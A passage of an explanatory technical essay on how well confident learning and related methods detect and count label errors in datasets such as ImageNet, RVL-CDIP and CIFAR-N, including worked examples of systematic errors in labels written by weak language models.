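ReImageNet has errors of its own. The annotators weren't wildlife experts, and they could see suggestions from AI models, which may have influenced them. In an earlier stage of the project, they reviewed difficult photographs where the model GPT-4o disagreed with their labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about half of these cases the annotators switched to GPT-4o's label or added it to their own.

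### Testing the ranking result with newer labels

The newer labels produce a similar reversal without relying on one auditing model to select the photographs. In Kisel and colleagues' 2026 comparison on 625 classes, the classifier EVA-02 ranked first of 13 models overall. It ranked 12th on single-class photographs whose old and new labels disagreed. InternVL3.5, a language model that can process images, ranked 11th overall and first on those photographs.

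Volkov and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole validation set. On the 2,763 photographs whose single new label differed from the original, three supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels scored 36% or 37%, although their overall accuracies on the original labels differed by more than four points. Three general-purpose language models that can process images scored about 46%. Training on ImageNet's labels seems to matter more for these photographs than how strong a classifier is.

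But these comparisons have a selection problem too. Among photographs whose new labels differ from the old ones, some of the new labels will be wrong. A model that predicts the old label for one of these photographs is marked wrong even when the old label is right, which penalises models that are good at predicting the original labels.

Volkov and colleagues scored the photographs whose labels the Mechanical Turk workers had corrected in 2021 with a third set of labels, which helps to show how much this matters. They used 1,398 of the 1,428 photographs, apparently leaving out 30 where the old and new labels were names for the same thing.

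| Model | All photographs, original labels | Correctable photographs, 2021 labels | Correctable photographs, ReImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.7% | 56.3% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 57.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 68.3% | 57.7% | 63.3% |

With the 2021 labels, EVA-02 loses its large overall lead and comes third of the four. With the ReImageNet labels, it is first again by more than five points. All the scores rise, partly because ReImageNet accepts any of several labels for some photographs, but EVA-02 gains about twice as much as the others. The annotators saw AI suggestions, but if these influenced the labels, they probably helped the language models rather than EVA-02.

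The change is even larger for the photographs to which *Are we done with ImageNet?* gave a single label that differed from the original. With that study's labels, EVA-02 scored 30% and GPT-5.4 scored 38%. With the ReImageNet labels, EVA-02 scored 71% and GPT-5.4 58%. The study had used several models to suggest labels, but this didn't prevent the problem.

Some of NASNet's fall in 2021 could therefore be due to mistakes in the corrected labels, which would fit with the experts rejecting about a fifth of the workers' corrections. Volkov and colleagues didn't test NASNet or ResNet-18, so we don't know how much of the gap between the two models would remain with the newer labels.

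## How accurate are its counts when people check the labels?

Checking a count of wrong labels requires knowing the right label for every example, including those the method didn't flag. In the expert review of ImageNet, the flagged photographs contained less than a third of the problems, but the experts checked only a sample of the unflagged ones. Fuller tests used a collection of scanned documents, where people reviewed every label, and photographs that already had trusted labels, which researchers paid new annotators to label again.

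### A full review of scanned documents

RVL-CDIP is a standard test for software that sorts scanned pages into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. Its 400,000 pages come from American tobacco company files made public through litigation. Nobody had published definitions of the categories, so *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* supplied its own. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years judging whether each page fitted its category. The project lead checked every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers. The reviewers' agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

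In the test set of 40,000 pages, the review found 4,317 label errors and left another 402 labels unsettled. The researchers counted both groups as wrong, which gives an error rate of 11.8%. They then ran Cleanlab with its default settings, using eleven auditing models trained on the separate training set. These are the results for six of the models:

| Auditing model | Agreement with original labels | Estimated error rate | Precision | Recall |
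|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (images) | 88.7% | 3.4% | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| AlexNet (images) | 89.3% | 4.5% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| VGG-16 (images) | 91.3% | 6.0% | 42.6% | 22.8% |
| RoBERTa (text) | 92.5% | 4.8% | 51.2% | 22.1% |
| LayoutLM (text and layout) | 93.4% | 4.5% | 52.1% | 20.6% |
| LayoutLMv3 (images, text and layout) | 94.8% | 2.0% | 57.1% | 10.5% |

Across all eleven models, the estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%. Between 39.7% and 57.1% of the flagged labels were wrong, compared with 11.8% for a random selection, so the flagged pages were worth checking first. But they contained only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels.

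LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model, gave the lowest estimate. Accuracy here means agreement with the original labels, including the wrong ones. LayoutLMv3's predictions differed from only 5.2% of the labels, so they must have matched more than half of the wrong ones. The other models' estimates show no steady trend with accuracy, and SqueezeNet, the least accurate, gave the second-lowest.

Changing the flagging rule helped only a little. Flagging every page where the model's top prediction differed from the label found between 23.5% and 38.4% of the wrong labels, with similar precision. There were 4,719 wrong labels, and checking that many pages, starting with the lowest label-quality scores, would have found at most 40% of them.

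Part of the gap comes from how the review defined an error. Reviewers could assign a new category to only 1,166 of the 4,719 pages. The others fitted no category, fitted several or remained unsettled, but confident learning assumes that every example has exactly one correct class in the dataset. If only the 1,166 count as errors, the true error rate is 2.9%, and the estimates no longer look too low. However, the method flagged only 11% to 26% of those 1,166 pages, so its estimated total is roughly right because most of the flags are on other pages.

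The researchers also repeated the test with corrected labels in both the training and test sets. The method still flagged 0.9% to 3.8% of the pages, compared with 2.2% to 6.6% before. Reviewers may have missed some errors, but many of the flagged pages are probably just hard for the models to classify.

Reviewing a random sample gave a much more accurate count. The same group had earlier reviewed 16,000 training pages and found problems with 9.8% of the labels, close to the 10.5% they found in their full review of the training set.

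### Memos labelled as letters

The letter category had the most wrong labels, at 30.7% of its test pages. Confident learning flagged 5.6% of the pages, which contained 12.3% of the wrong labels. About half of the pages wrongly labeled as letters in the whole collection fit no category. Reviewers moved 3,878 of the others to a different category, including 3,253 that were memos.

About 12% of all the memos in the collection were labelled "letter". If the test set is like the rest of the collection, it has about 320 of these memos. The method found only about 93 wrong "letter" labels in the test set, so it found at most 30% of the mislabelled memos. If the mislabelled memos had been a random 12%, a good model would have given every memo a probability of about 0.12 for "letter", and the method would have found nearly all the errors, as it did for the leopards labelled "jaguar".

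The mislabelled memos were therefore probably not a random selection. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* attributes such errors to category boundaries that nobody had defined, so the same mistakes recur in the training and test sets. If archive staff labelled most memos on headed paper as letters, a model trained on those labels would learn to predict "letter" for new memos on headed paper, and its predictions would agree with the wrong labels. Brodley and Friedl had warned that held-out data can't reveal systematic mistakes of this kind.

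Duplicate pages are unlikely to be the main reason the method misses wrong labels. About 35% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set, so a model could have memorised the wrong label from the copy. But specifications have the most near-copies, at 82%, and the method found 36% of their wrong labels. It found a far smaller share for letters, only 12% of which have a near-copy.

According to the reviewers' criteria, the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear, so another team might have accepted more of the original labels. Confident learning can find pages that depart from the usual labelling, but it can't determine whether that labelling fits a definition written later.

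### Human labels for CIFAR photographs

Confident learning does much better on CIFAR-10N, which gives each CIFAR-10 training image three new labels from Mechanical Turk workers. The original labels are treated as correct. The "aggregate" set uses the majority label, "random-1" uses one worker's label, and "worst" uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one. CIFAR-100N has 100 classes and one new label per image. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

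Li and colleagues tested confident learning on these datasets with four-fold cross-validation and an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10H, they drew one person's label at random for each image. They also included two versions of CIFAR-10 with random artificial errors, and Food-101N, a set of food photographs labelled with the web search that found them.

They measured the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The results are for 5,000 examples from each dataset:

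| Labels | True error rate | Estimated rate | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N aggregate | 8.3% | 5.8% | 92% | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10N random-1 | 16.5% | 14.4% | 94% | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10N worst | 39.4% | 34.3% | 93% | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20.3% | 20.5% | 96% | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 58.4% | 54.9% | 97% | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10H, one annotator | 5.2% | 4.1% | 83% | 0.981 |
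| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 34.7% | 84% | 0.925 |
| Food-101N | 19.2% | 19.8% | 46% | 0.891 |

On the first five sets, the estimates are 70% to 101% of the true rate. They are too low for all the human labels, but by much less than on RVL-CDIP.

The estimate for Food-101N is almost exactly right, but more than half of the flagged labels are correct. Li and colleagues explain this with an identity that holds when the estimate is the share of examples flagged:

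estimated rate = true rate × recall / precision.

An accurate count of label errors doesn't mean that the method has found the mislabeled examples, because the count is correct whenever recall equals precision, even if both are low. For Food-101N, both are a little under one half.

The method also flagged 4.6% of the images in the original CIFAR-100, which the researchers treated as free of errors. Some of these flags may be real errors, since the earlier study of test sets confirmed hundreds of them in CIFAR-100. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, found that such errors can affect detection scores. With 10% artificial errors, confident learning had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.50 on CIFAR-100. It scored 0.58 on a version of the test set with the known label errors removed, though the training procedure also differed slightly.

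The estimate also depends on the quality of the images. When Li and colleagues added grainy noise to held-out images without changing any labels, confident learning overestimated the label error rate by up to 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 5 to 29 points on CIFAR-100. A batch of poor-quality scans could therefore get a high count of label errors just because the model classifies them poorly.

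Li and colleagues compared these results with their gradient method, which looks at the pattern of weight changes each example would cause. The method flags an example if this pattern fits the class average better after the label is switched to the closest other class. Over eleven noisy datasets, the two methods ranked labels about equally well, with an average AUC of 0.969 for confident learning and 0.958 for the gradient method. Confident learning estimated the error rate more accurately, at 93% of the true rate on average compared with 74%, but a smaller share of its flags were correct (85% compared with 94%). Retraining without the flagged examples gave almost the same test accuracy for both methods, 90.3% and 90.2%.

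### Is cross-validation necessary?

Pickler and colleagues tested whether cross-validation is worth the extra training. They compared out-of-sample predictions with in-sample ones, which come from a single model trained on all the data. Each method flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, and they scored it by the share of wrong labels it missed.

Their most reliable score averages one model's predicted probabilities over every pass through the data, then compares the given label with its strongest rival. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels missed by this averaged margin and by two confident learning rules:

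| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Averaged margin, one model | Off-diagonal counts, one model | Off-diagonal counts, cross-validated | Top prediction, one model | Top prediction, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20%, spread over all classes | 7.2 | 34.8 | 23.8 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 20%, each class confused with one other | 6.1 | 25.9 | 23.1 | 10.9 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-10N aggregate, 9% | 23.4 | 80.4 | 52.5 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
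| CIFAR-10N worst, 40% | 12.6 | 34.5 | 27.8 | 15.9 | 16.9 |
| Clothing1M, 38% | 28.4 | 43.0 | 41.6 | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| Food-101N, 19% | 35.1 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 44.0 | 44.5 |

Cross-validation helped the off-diagonal rule on all six datasets, most on the aggregate labels. Its effect on the top-prediction rule was mixed, and it hurt that rule badly when each class was confused with only one other. On every dataset, the averaged margin from a single model missed fewer errors than either rule.

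The comparison puts the off-diagonal rule at a disadvantage because the rule often flags fewer examples than the test requires, and the test fills the remaining places effectively at random. Pickler and colleagues therefore also compared the methods using the number of examples that the cross-validated rule flagged by itself. The averaged margin still did better, missing 40.5% of the errors on Food-101N, while the off-diagonal rule missed 68.1%. On Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs, the difference was small, at 50.1% and 52.1%.

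The best score depended on the type of noise. When each class in CIFAR-100 was confused with only one other, the averaged margin missed 17.7% of the errors and averaged self-confidence missed 41.4%. A margin suits this kind of noise because it compares the label with the likely alternative. When the errors were spread over all classes, the two scores were nearly equal. Self-confidence was slightly better on Food-101N, and Kuan and Mueller had also found it better on food photographs. On seven tabular datasets with random errors, no score was consistently best.

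Pickler and colleagues suggest that cross-validation often fails to help because each model trains on less data and because some models may be more confident than others, which distorts a ranking that combines their predictions. They didn't test either explanation. Cross-validation did help on some tabular datasets where the single model had memorised many wrong labels. On one dataset of human movements, it reduced the share of errors missed by the top-prediction rule from 57.4% to 25.6%, but the averaged margin from one model missed only 8.3% on the same dataset.

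This benchmark tests only how well a method finds wrong labels. Li and colleagues give some evidence on whether a single model can also count them. They trained a model for two passes through the data, then counted the labels that differed from its top prediction. This gave estimated error rates of 9.1%, 17.7% and 39.5% for the three CIFAR-10N sets and 42.0% for CIFAR-100N, all closer to the true rates than confident learning's estimates.

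That simple count is accurate only if training stops at the right time, and someone with a new dataset wouldn't know when that was. After 40 passes, memorisation had reduced the count to below 1% for all four sets. On CIFAR-10H, which has far fewer images, the model still disagreed with 27% of the labels after two passes, though only 5.2% were wrong.

### Scattered mistakes and repeated ones

Confident learning ranked the labels in the CIFAR-10H test very well, even though people's mistakes were related to the image. Of the wrong labels, 62% were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators chose the true class, compared with 10% of the right labels. One person may call a blurred cat a dog, but most people who label similar pictures will call them cats, so the model learns the right answer from the other examples.

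Many of the labeling mistakes in RVL-CDIP seem to have followed a shared convention. If most pages of a similar kind have the same wrong label, a model learns to predict that label, and the few correctly labeled ones may then look like errors. This can happen even if the dataset's overall error rate is low. The next section gives the calculation for labels written by a weak model.

Pickler and colleagues noticed an extreme case in Clothing1M, where one of the 14 classes had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. Most of the methods they tested did no better on that class than choosing at random.

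Confident learning can perform poorly when the same labeling mistake is repeated, even if most labels in each class are right and the noise is class-conditional. Li and colleagues relabeled 40% of the images in every CIFAR-100 class as one similar class. Confident learning's AUC fell to 0.691, and only 56% of the labels it flagged were actually wrong. It estimated an error rate of 47.4%, when the true rate was 39.9%. The gradient method ranked the labels much better, with an AUC of 0.935, but its error rate estimate of 26.7% was less accurate.

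The class thresholds help explain this. A perfect model would give each image a probability of 0.60 for its true class and 0.40 for the similar class. Among the images with a given label, 60% belong to that class and 40% to the similar one, so the threshold is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.52. The predicted probability of the given label is only 0.08 above the threshold when the label is correct and only 0.12 below it when the label is wrong. A real model can easily make errors that large, especially when distinguishing two kinds of tree.

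Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, trained a simple classifier on eight tabular datasets and created artificial errors by changing the labels in which it had the least confidence. On average, ranking labels by confident learning's normalized margin worked about as well as a weighted combination of eight detectors. Both generally did better at higher error rates, which Ali and colleagues attribute to there being more errors to find.

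The way they created the errors may be another reason. The labels to which the classifier gives the lowest probability are mostly on examples it misclassifies. With only two classes, changing such a label makes it match the classifier's wrong prediction. The auditing model was the same type of classifier, so it would probably make the same mistake, and the new label would look correct. At low error rates, this could apply to nearly all the changed labels.

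## What does the class-conditional assumption miss when a weak model wrote the labels?

A model with fixed weights, set to give its most probable answer, labels the same input the same way every time, and it usually labels similar inputs alike. If it mislabels one sarcastic film review as "positive", it will probably mislabel most reviews with that kind of sarcasm. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls this systematic error, and gives consistent mistakes on certain topics as an example. Random error also occurs, for instance when a language model samples its answers and chance decides between two labels. Confident learning's assumption fits random error better, because the chance of a systematic error depends on what the review says as well as on its true class.

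An auditing model trained on these weak labels learns that such reviews are "positive". As Brodley and Friedl warned, cross-validation doesn't prevent this. If the dataset has 100 of these reviews and is split into five parts, each model trains on about 80 of them, nearly all with the same wrong label. It then predicts that label for the other 20, so the errors look like correct labels.

### Three datasets with the same error rate

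Three invented datasets show how much this can matter. Each has 500 true A's and 500 true B's, with 20% of each class mislabeled, for a total of 200 errors. Suppose the auditing model has learned exactly how likely each kind of example is to get each label, so that any failure comes from the pattern of errors rather than from poor training.

In case 1 the errors are random. Every true A has a p(A) of 0.80 and every true B has a p(A) of 0.20. The examples labelled A are 400 true A's and 100 true B's, so the threshold is

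t_A = 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68,

and t_B is the same. Every example passes the threshold for its true class. The method estimates an error rate of 20% and flags all 200 errors.

In case 2, each class contains 100 examples of a recognisable kind, like the sarcastic reviews. The weak model mislabels all 100 and labels the other 400 in that class correctly. The auditing model can now predict every given label with a probability of 1, so both thresholds are 1 and every example meets the threshold for its given label. The method estimates an error rate of 0% and flags nothing.

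Case 3 is in between. The weak model mislabels 5% of the 400 easy examples in each class and 80% of the 100 hard ones, which is 20 + 80 = 100 errors per class. A weak model with fixed answers could produce this mixture if the auditing model can't distinguish the hard examples that the weak model gets right from those it gets wrong. The examples labelled A are:

| Examples labelled A | Number | p(A) | p(B) | Given label | Result |
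|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy A's | 380 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Right | Counted as A |
| Hard A's | 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Right | Not counted |
| Easy B's | 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Wrong | Counted as B |
| Hard B's | 80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Wrong | Not counted |

The threshold is

t_A = (380 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.05 + 80 × 0.80) / 500 = 0.86.

No hard example reaches the threshold for either class, so the counts include only easy examples. The row of counts is [380, 20], which rescales to [475, 25], giving an estimated error rate of 5%. That estimate would be right if the hard examples had the same error rate as the easy ones, but their error rate is 16 times as high.

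The off-diagonal rule flags 40 of the 200 errors and no correct labels. Pruning by class flags 50 labels, but the extra ten are hard examples with correct labels. Flagging every label that differs from the top prediction selects 80 labels, half of which are correct.

| | Case 1: random | Case 2: one kind always wrong | Case 3: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Class thresholds | 0.68 | 1 | 0.86 |
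| Estimated error rate | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| Errors flagged (off-diagonal rule) | 200 | 0 | 40 |

All three datasets have the same joint distribution and the same noise transition matrix, in which a member of either class gets the wrong label with probability 0.20. Under the class-conditional assumption, they are therefore the same problem, although the results range from perfect to useless.

The thresholds show why. If e is the chance of a wrong label for a particular kind of example, the threshold in each of these datasets is

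t = 1 − 2 × (average of e × (1 − e)).

The product e × (1 − e) is zero when the error rate e is 0 or 1, so an error that always happens raises the threshold as much as a label that is always right. Average self-confidence measures how predictable the labels are, and a weak model's mistakes can be very predictable.

With random errors on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues got results close to case 1. When they switched labels in five of the classes to one fixed similar class, the estimated error rate was 17.4% and the true rate was 20.1%. The estimate was still fairly close when similar classes were confused, provided the affected photographs were chosen at random.

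### Ranking the labels in case 3

Sorting by self-confidence works much better than counting in case 3. For each given class, the order is:

1. 20 wrong labels, at 0.05
2. 20 right labels, at 0.20
3. 80 wrong labels, at 0.80
4. 380 right labels, at 0.95

Someone who checks the first 120 labels in each class, 240 in total, will find all 200 errors. A random sample of 240 labels would contain about 48. The AUC within each class is 0.96, about as good as confident learning's results on human labels for CIFAR-10.

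A reviewer would struggle to know when to stop. Checking 25 labels per class, in line with the estimated count, finds only the first 20 errors. A reviewer who ignores the count and continues until the errors run out will see 20 wrong labels followed by 20 right ones. Many people would stop there, just before the largest group of errors. A real auditing model would also be less exact, and a small inaccuracy would be enough to mix the labels at 0.80 with those at 0.95.

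In case 2 the ranking is no help at all, because every label has a self-confidence of 1.

Errors that depend on the input don't always spoil the ranking, though. Suppose the weak model mislabels 15% of the easy examples and 40% of the hard ones, which again makes 100 errors per class. The estimated error rate is 15%, still too low, but all the wrong labels rank before all the right ones. A wrong label has a self-confidence of e and a right label has 1 − e, so the order is perfect if e is below one half for every example. Im and Grigas (2023) describe a related earlier result in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. If the chance of a wrong label varies between inputs but is the same for both classes at each input, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels.

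What matters is whether wrong labels outnumber right ones among inputs that look alike to the auditing model. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, built a measure around this, called relative signal strength. With two classes, it is

(p(given label A) − ½) / (p(true label A) − ½),

or zero if that is negative, with both probabilities taken at a particular input. It is 0.6 for every example in case 1. In case 3 it is 0.9 for the easy examples and zero for the hard ones. In case 2 it is 1 for the correctly labelled examples and zero for the rest.

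### Errors that look exactly like correct labels

Better thresholds wouldn't solve case 2. A second dataset could have the same 1,000 inputs and the same labels, with every label correct. For the film reviews, this could happen if the person who requested the labels wanted "positive" to mean that a review uses positive words, whatever the writer meant. The sarcastic reviews would then be labeled correctly.

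Any method that uses only the inputs and given labels receives the same data in both situations, so it must produce the same estimate. An estimate of 0% is 20 points too low for the first dataset, 20% is 20 points too high for the second, and 10% is off by 10 points for both. A better auditing model or more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

The leopard and jaguar example raised a similar problem, because 80 apparent errors could have been correct labels on animals that looked like the other species. We resolved it by assuming that the species can always be identified from the photograph. The same assumption doesn't help here, because the true class is certain from the input in both datasets.

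Im and Grigas proved that having some certain examples, or anchor points, isn't enough either. Their proof uses three inputs, a, b and c, where a is always positive and c is always negative. Here is a version with numbers for input b:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Positives labelled negative | 20% | 0% |
| Negatives labelled positive | 0% | 20% |
| Labelled positive | 50% | 50% |

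The best prediction for b is positive in world 1 and negative in world 2, but the labels look the same in both, so a method can't use them to tell which prediction is right. Im and Grigas show that in the worse of the two worlds, a method's average error rate must exceed the best possible one by at least ρ/16, where ρ is an upper limit on the sum of the two error rates at any input. With ρ = 0.4, that is 2.5 percentage points. This gap is small but doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. In this example, 12.5% of the b labels are wrong in each world, so a method could correctly estimate how many labels are wrong and still be unable to identify which ones to flag.

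Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues have a larger bound for inputs with no signal. If these can make up a share ε of the data and there are K classes, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε × (K − 1)/K. For cases 2 and 3, where ε is 0.2, that is 10%. The bound is for training a classifier, but it also limits error detection, because with two classes a complete list of the wrong labels would give all the true labels, and a classifier trained on those could beat the bound. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues also found that ordinary training, without noise correction, comes close to the best possible guarantee.

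Weak-to-strong training has the same problem. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies students that learn numerical labels from weak supervisors, and constructs two worlds with the same inputs and the same weak labels. The student's mean squared error is higher than its supervisor's in one world (4.25 against 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 against 11.25). Without any labels known to be correct, every procedure for predicting whether the student will do better than its supervisor is wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

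Collecting more labels for each example helps only if the labels' errors are independent. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) states that each example needs at least 2C − 1 noisy labels for C classes, which is 19 for ten classes. But a weak model that always misreads a certain kind of sarcasm will give the same wrong label all 19 times. The paper proposes taking the extra labels from an example's nearest neighbours, but the neighbours of a misread example probably have the same wrong label.

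### When the auditing model doesn't copy the errors

Case 2 assumed that the auditing model reproduces the weak model's mistakes perfectly. It may not, and there are several reasons why.

One possibility is that the auditing model can't recognise the pattern in the weak model's errors. Suppose the weak model mislabels photographs with a watermark in the corner, and the auditing model crops the corners off. The auditing model can't distinguish the mislabelled A's from the others, so it gives every A a p(A) of 0.80. The calculation is the same as in case 1, and confident learning finds all 200 errors. A less capable auditing model can therefore find more errors than a better one. The undercount in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* may be partly due to auditing models that had learned the labelling patterns.

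Li and Cai describe the same effect in weak-to-strong training. A student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds. The student's error is 3 in the world where it can't represent the largest part of the supervisors' error, and 6 in the world where it can.

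Relying on this would be unwise when a strong model audits a weak one, because the stronger model can probably recognise most of the patterns that mislead the weaker one. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that strong models overfit their weak supervisors' wrong labels, which they attribute to the strong models' ability to fit almost anything.

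A group of similar errors may also be too small to learn from. If only five reviews share a kind of sarcasm, each cross-validation model trains on about four of them. That is probably too few to outweigh hundreds of ordinary reviews, so the model may predict the true label, much as it would for a random error.

Errors near the weak model's decision boundary are a partial exception. Suppose the examples lie on a scale from 0 to 1, with true class A below 0.5 and B above, but the weak model labels everything below 0.6 as A. Its labels between 0.5 and 0.6 are then wrong. An auditing model whose predictions change gradually will give A and B similar probabilities around 0.6, so the error at 0.59 gets a low self-confidence and a high place in the ranking, but so does the correct label at 0.61. The error won't affect the count, because p(B) is below one half and well below the threshold for B.

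Such errors may also do less harm. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared artificial errors, created from a model's own uncertainty, with errors made by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. With the same number of wrong labels, the errors based on uncertainty did less damage in all ten datasets. Kim and colleagues suggest that examples near the boundary were uncertain anyway, so mislabelling them changes less.

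The most hopeful exception is an auditing model pretrained on a huge amount of text, which may have learned to recognise sarcasm before it saw any weak labels. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that this can work in a simplified setting, where the student learns easy features from its teacher and uses its own pretraining for the hard ones. But *Trust Functions* (2026) describes recent theory in which students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes correction possible.

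How strongly would the model have to resist? Go back to case 2, and suppose that it gives each mislabelled example a probability q for its true class, while the correctly labelled ones stay at 1. The threshold becomes

t = (400 × 1 + 100 × (1 − q)) / 500 = 1 − 0.2q.

A mislabelled example passes the threshold for its true class only if q, the model's probability for that class, is at least 1 − 0.2q, or about 0.83. If q is 0.80, confident learning estimates an error rate of 0%, even though the model gives the right class by far the highest probability for all 200 errors. At 0.84 the estimate is 20%. The ranking improves at much lower values, since any q above zero ranks all the wrong labels as more likely to be errors than the right ones.

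### How language models' errors are distributed

Studies of real language-model labels give some idea of which case is most realistic. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-70b label SemEval, a dataset for classifying how two things in a sentence are related. About half of the model's labels were wrong. The model's accuracy varied a lot between the nine classes, its mistakes reflected how the classes are related, and other language models made similar mistakes. Random artificial errors, by contrast, gave every class roughly the same error rate. Ye and colleagues concluded that the language model's errors were closer to those of real-world labels, which here came from 164 rules written by experts.

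These comparisons used tables of class-to-class errors, which can't show whether mistakes depend on the individual sentence. Class-conditional noise can also have uneven rates and favour related classes. The training results say more. Ye and colleagues trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on each set of labels and tested it on correct ones:

| Source of the SemEval labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of BERT trained on them |
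|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 50.0% | 65.1% |
| Artificial errors that depend on the input | 50.0% | 59.8% |
| Artificial errors towards a similar class | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3-70b | 47.5% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 52.7% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405b | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.5% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral-8x22b | 42.7% | 49.3% |

BERT was 15 points more accurate than the labels when the errors were random. With labels from the five language models, the difference was between −0.4 and 7.6 points. We would expect this if BERT had learned many of the language models' mistakes, though similar accuracy doesn't prove that it made the same ones. The dataset is also small (1,749 training examples).

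Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether label errors depend on the input. They used graph data, in which links connect items such as books or research papers, and had GPT-4o-mini choose each item's category from its text. The model put *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World", an understandable mistake that it would probably repeat for similar books.

They then produced ten sets of noisy labels for Cora-ML, a dataset of research papers, and counted how often each paper was mislabelled. When the errors were random, most papers were mislabelled about three times out of ten, which matches the 31% error rate. The chance of a given paper being mislabelled all ten times is then about 1 in 140,000. GPT-4o-mini, however, mislabelled the same papers again and again. This is good evidence that its errors aren't purely random within each class, and it means that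 repeating the labelling wouldn't reveal most of them.

The researchers trained GraphSAGE, a neural network for graph data, on the different labels. These are the results for five of the ten datasets, with equal numbers of random and GPT-4o-mini errors:

| Dataset | Share of GPT-4o-mini's labels that are right | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with random errors | Accuracy with GPT-4o-mini's labels |
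|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 69.4% | 87.0% | 73.6% | 70.3% |
| WikiCS | 69.1% | 78.4% | 70.0% | 65.1% |
| Product-s | 69.7% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 65.5% |
| History | 67.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 66.5% |
| Photo | 64.4% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 59.3% |

On the History dataset of books, random errors in 32% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one point, while GPT-4o-mini's errors lowered it by nearly 17. The network trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels ended up about as accurate as those labels, as BERT did. Of the six kinds of noise in the study, GPT-4o-mini's did the most damage on seven of the ten datasets. On the other three, errors that always replaced a given class with the same wrong class did more damage.

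GPT-4o-mini's errors were also hard to find. Kim and colleagues tried using each label's training loss, which is high when the model gives the label a low probability. With GraphSAGE, the AUC averaged 0.60 over the ten datasets, or 0.75 if they chose the best point in training with hindsight. A detector they trained on known errors averaged only 0.76. None of these methods is confident learning, which uses out-of-sample probabilities, but the loss results are discouraging because self-confidence also comes from the probability of the given label.

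Weak models' errors vary too much to assume a standard pattern. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studied language models that mark names in text. On BC5CDR, which has two types of name, the model mostly missed names and rarely gave one the wrong type. On NoiseBench, a set of news text, changing the prompt produced quite different mixtures of errors, often with many wrong types. A weak model's errors on one task may therefore be a poor guide to its errors on the next, or even on the same task with a new prompt.

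### A benchmark with adjustable errors

Natural label errors are hard to study because nobody controls what causes them. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) made the inputs harder to classify. They blurred photographs, lowered their contrast or deleted values from tables, then had four or five models classify the results. For each example, they took the training label from one of these models, chosen at random. Their benchmark has 90 settings based on CIFAR-10, MNIST and the Adult census dataset, with 6% to 75% of the labels wrong.

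They measured how much the noise depends on the individual example by taking the average squared distance between each example's label probabilities and the average probabilities for its class. This distance is zero for class-conditional noise, as in case 1, and is 0.32 for case 2 and 0.18 for case 3. It was above zero in all 90 settings, which alone means little, because any difference in how the models treated members of the same class would make it positive. But for heavily degraded CIFAR-10 images, it was mostly between 0.14 and 0.22, similar to case 3.

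Islam and colleagues then compared their labels with those of an older benchmark, PL-IDN, in which imperfect models label unaltered images. They tested ordinary training and Co-Teaching, which assumes that examples with a low loss have the right labels. All the networks below trained on the original, undamaged images:

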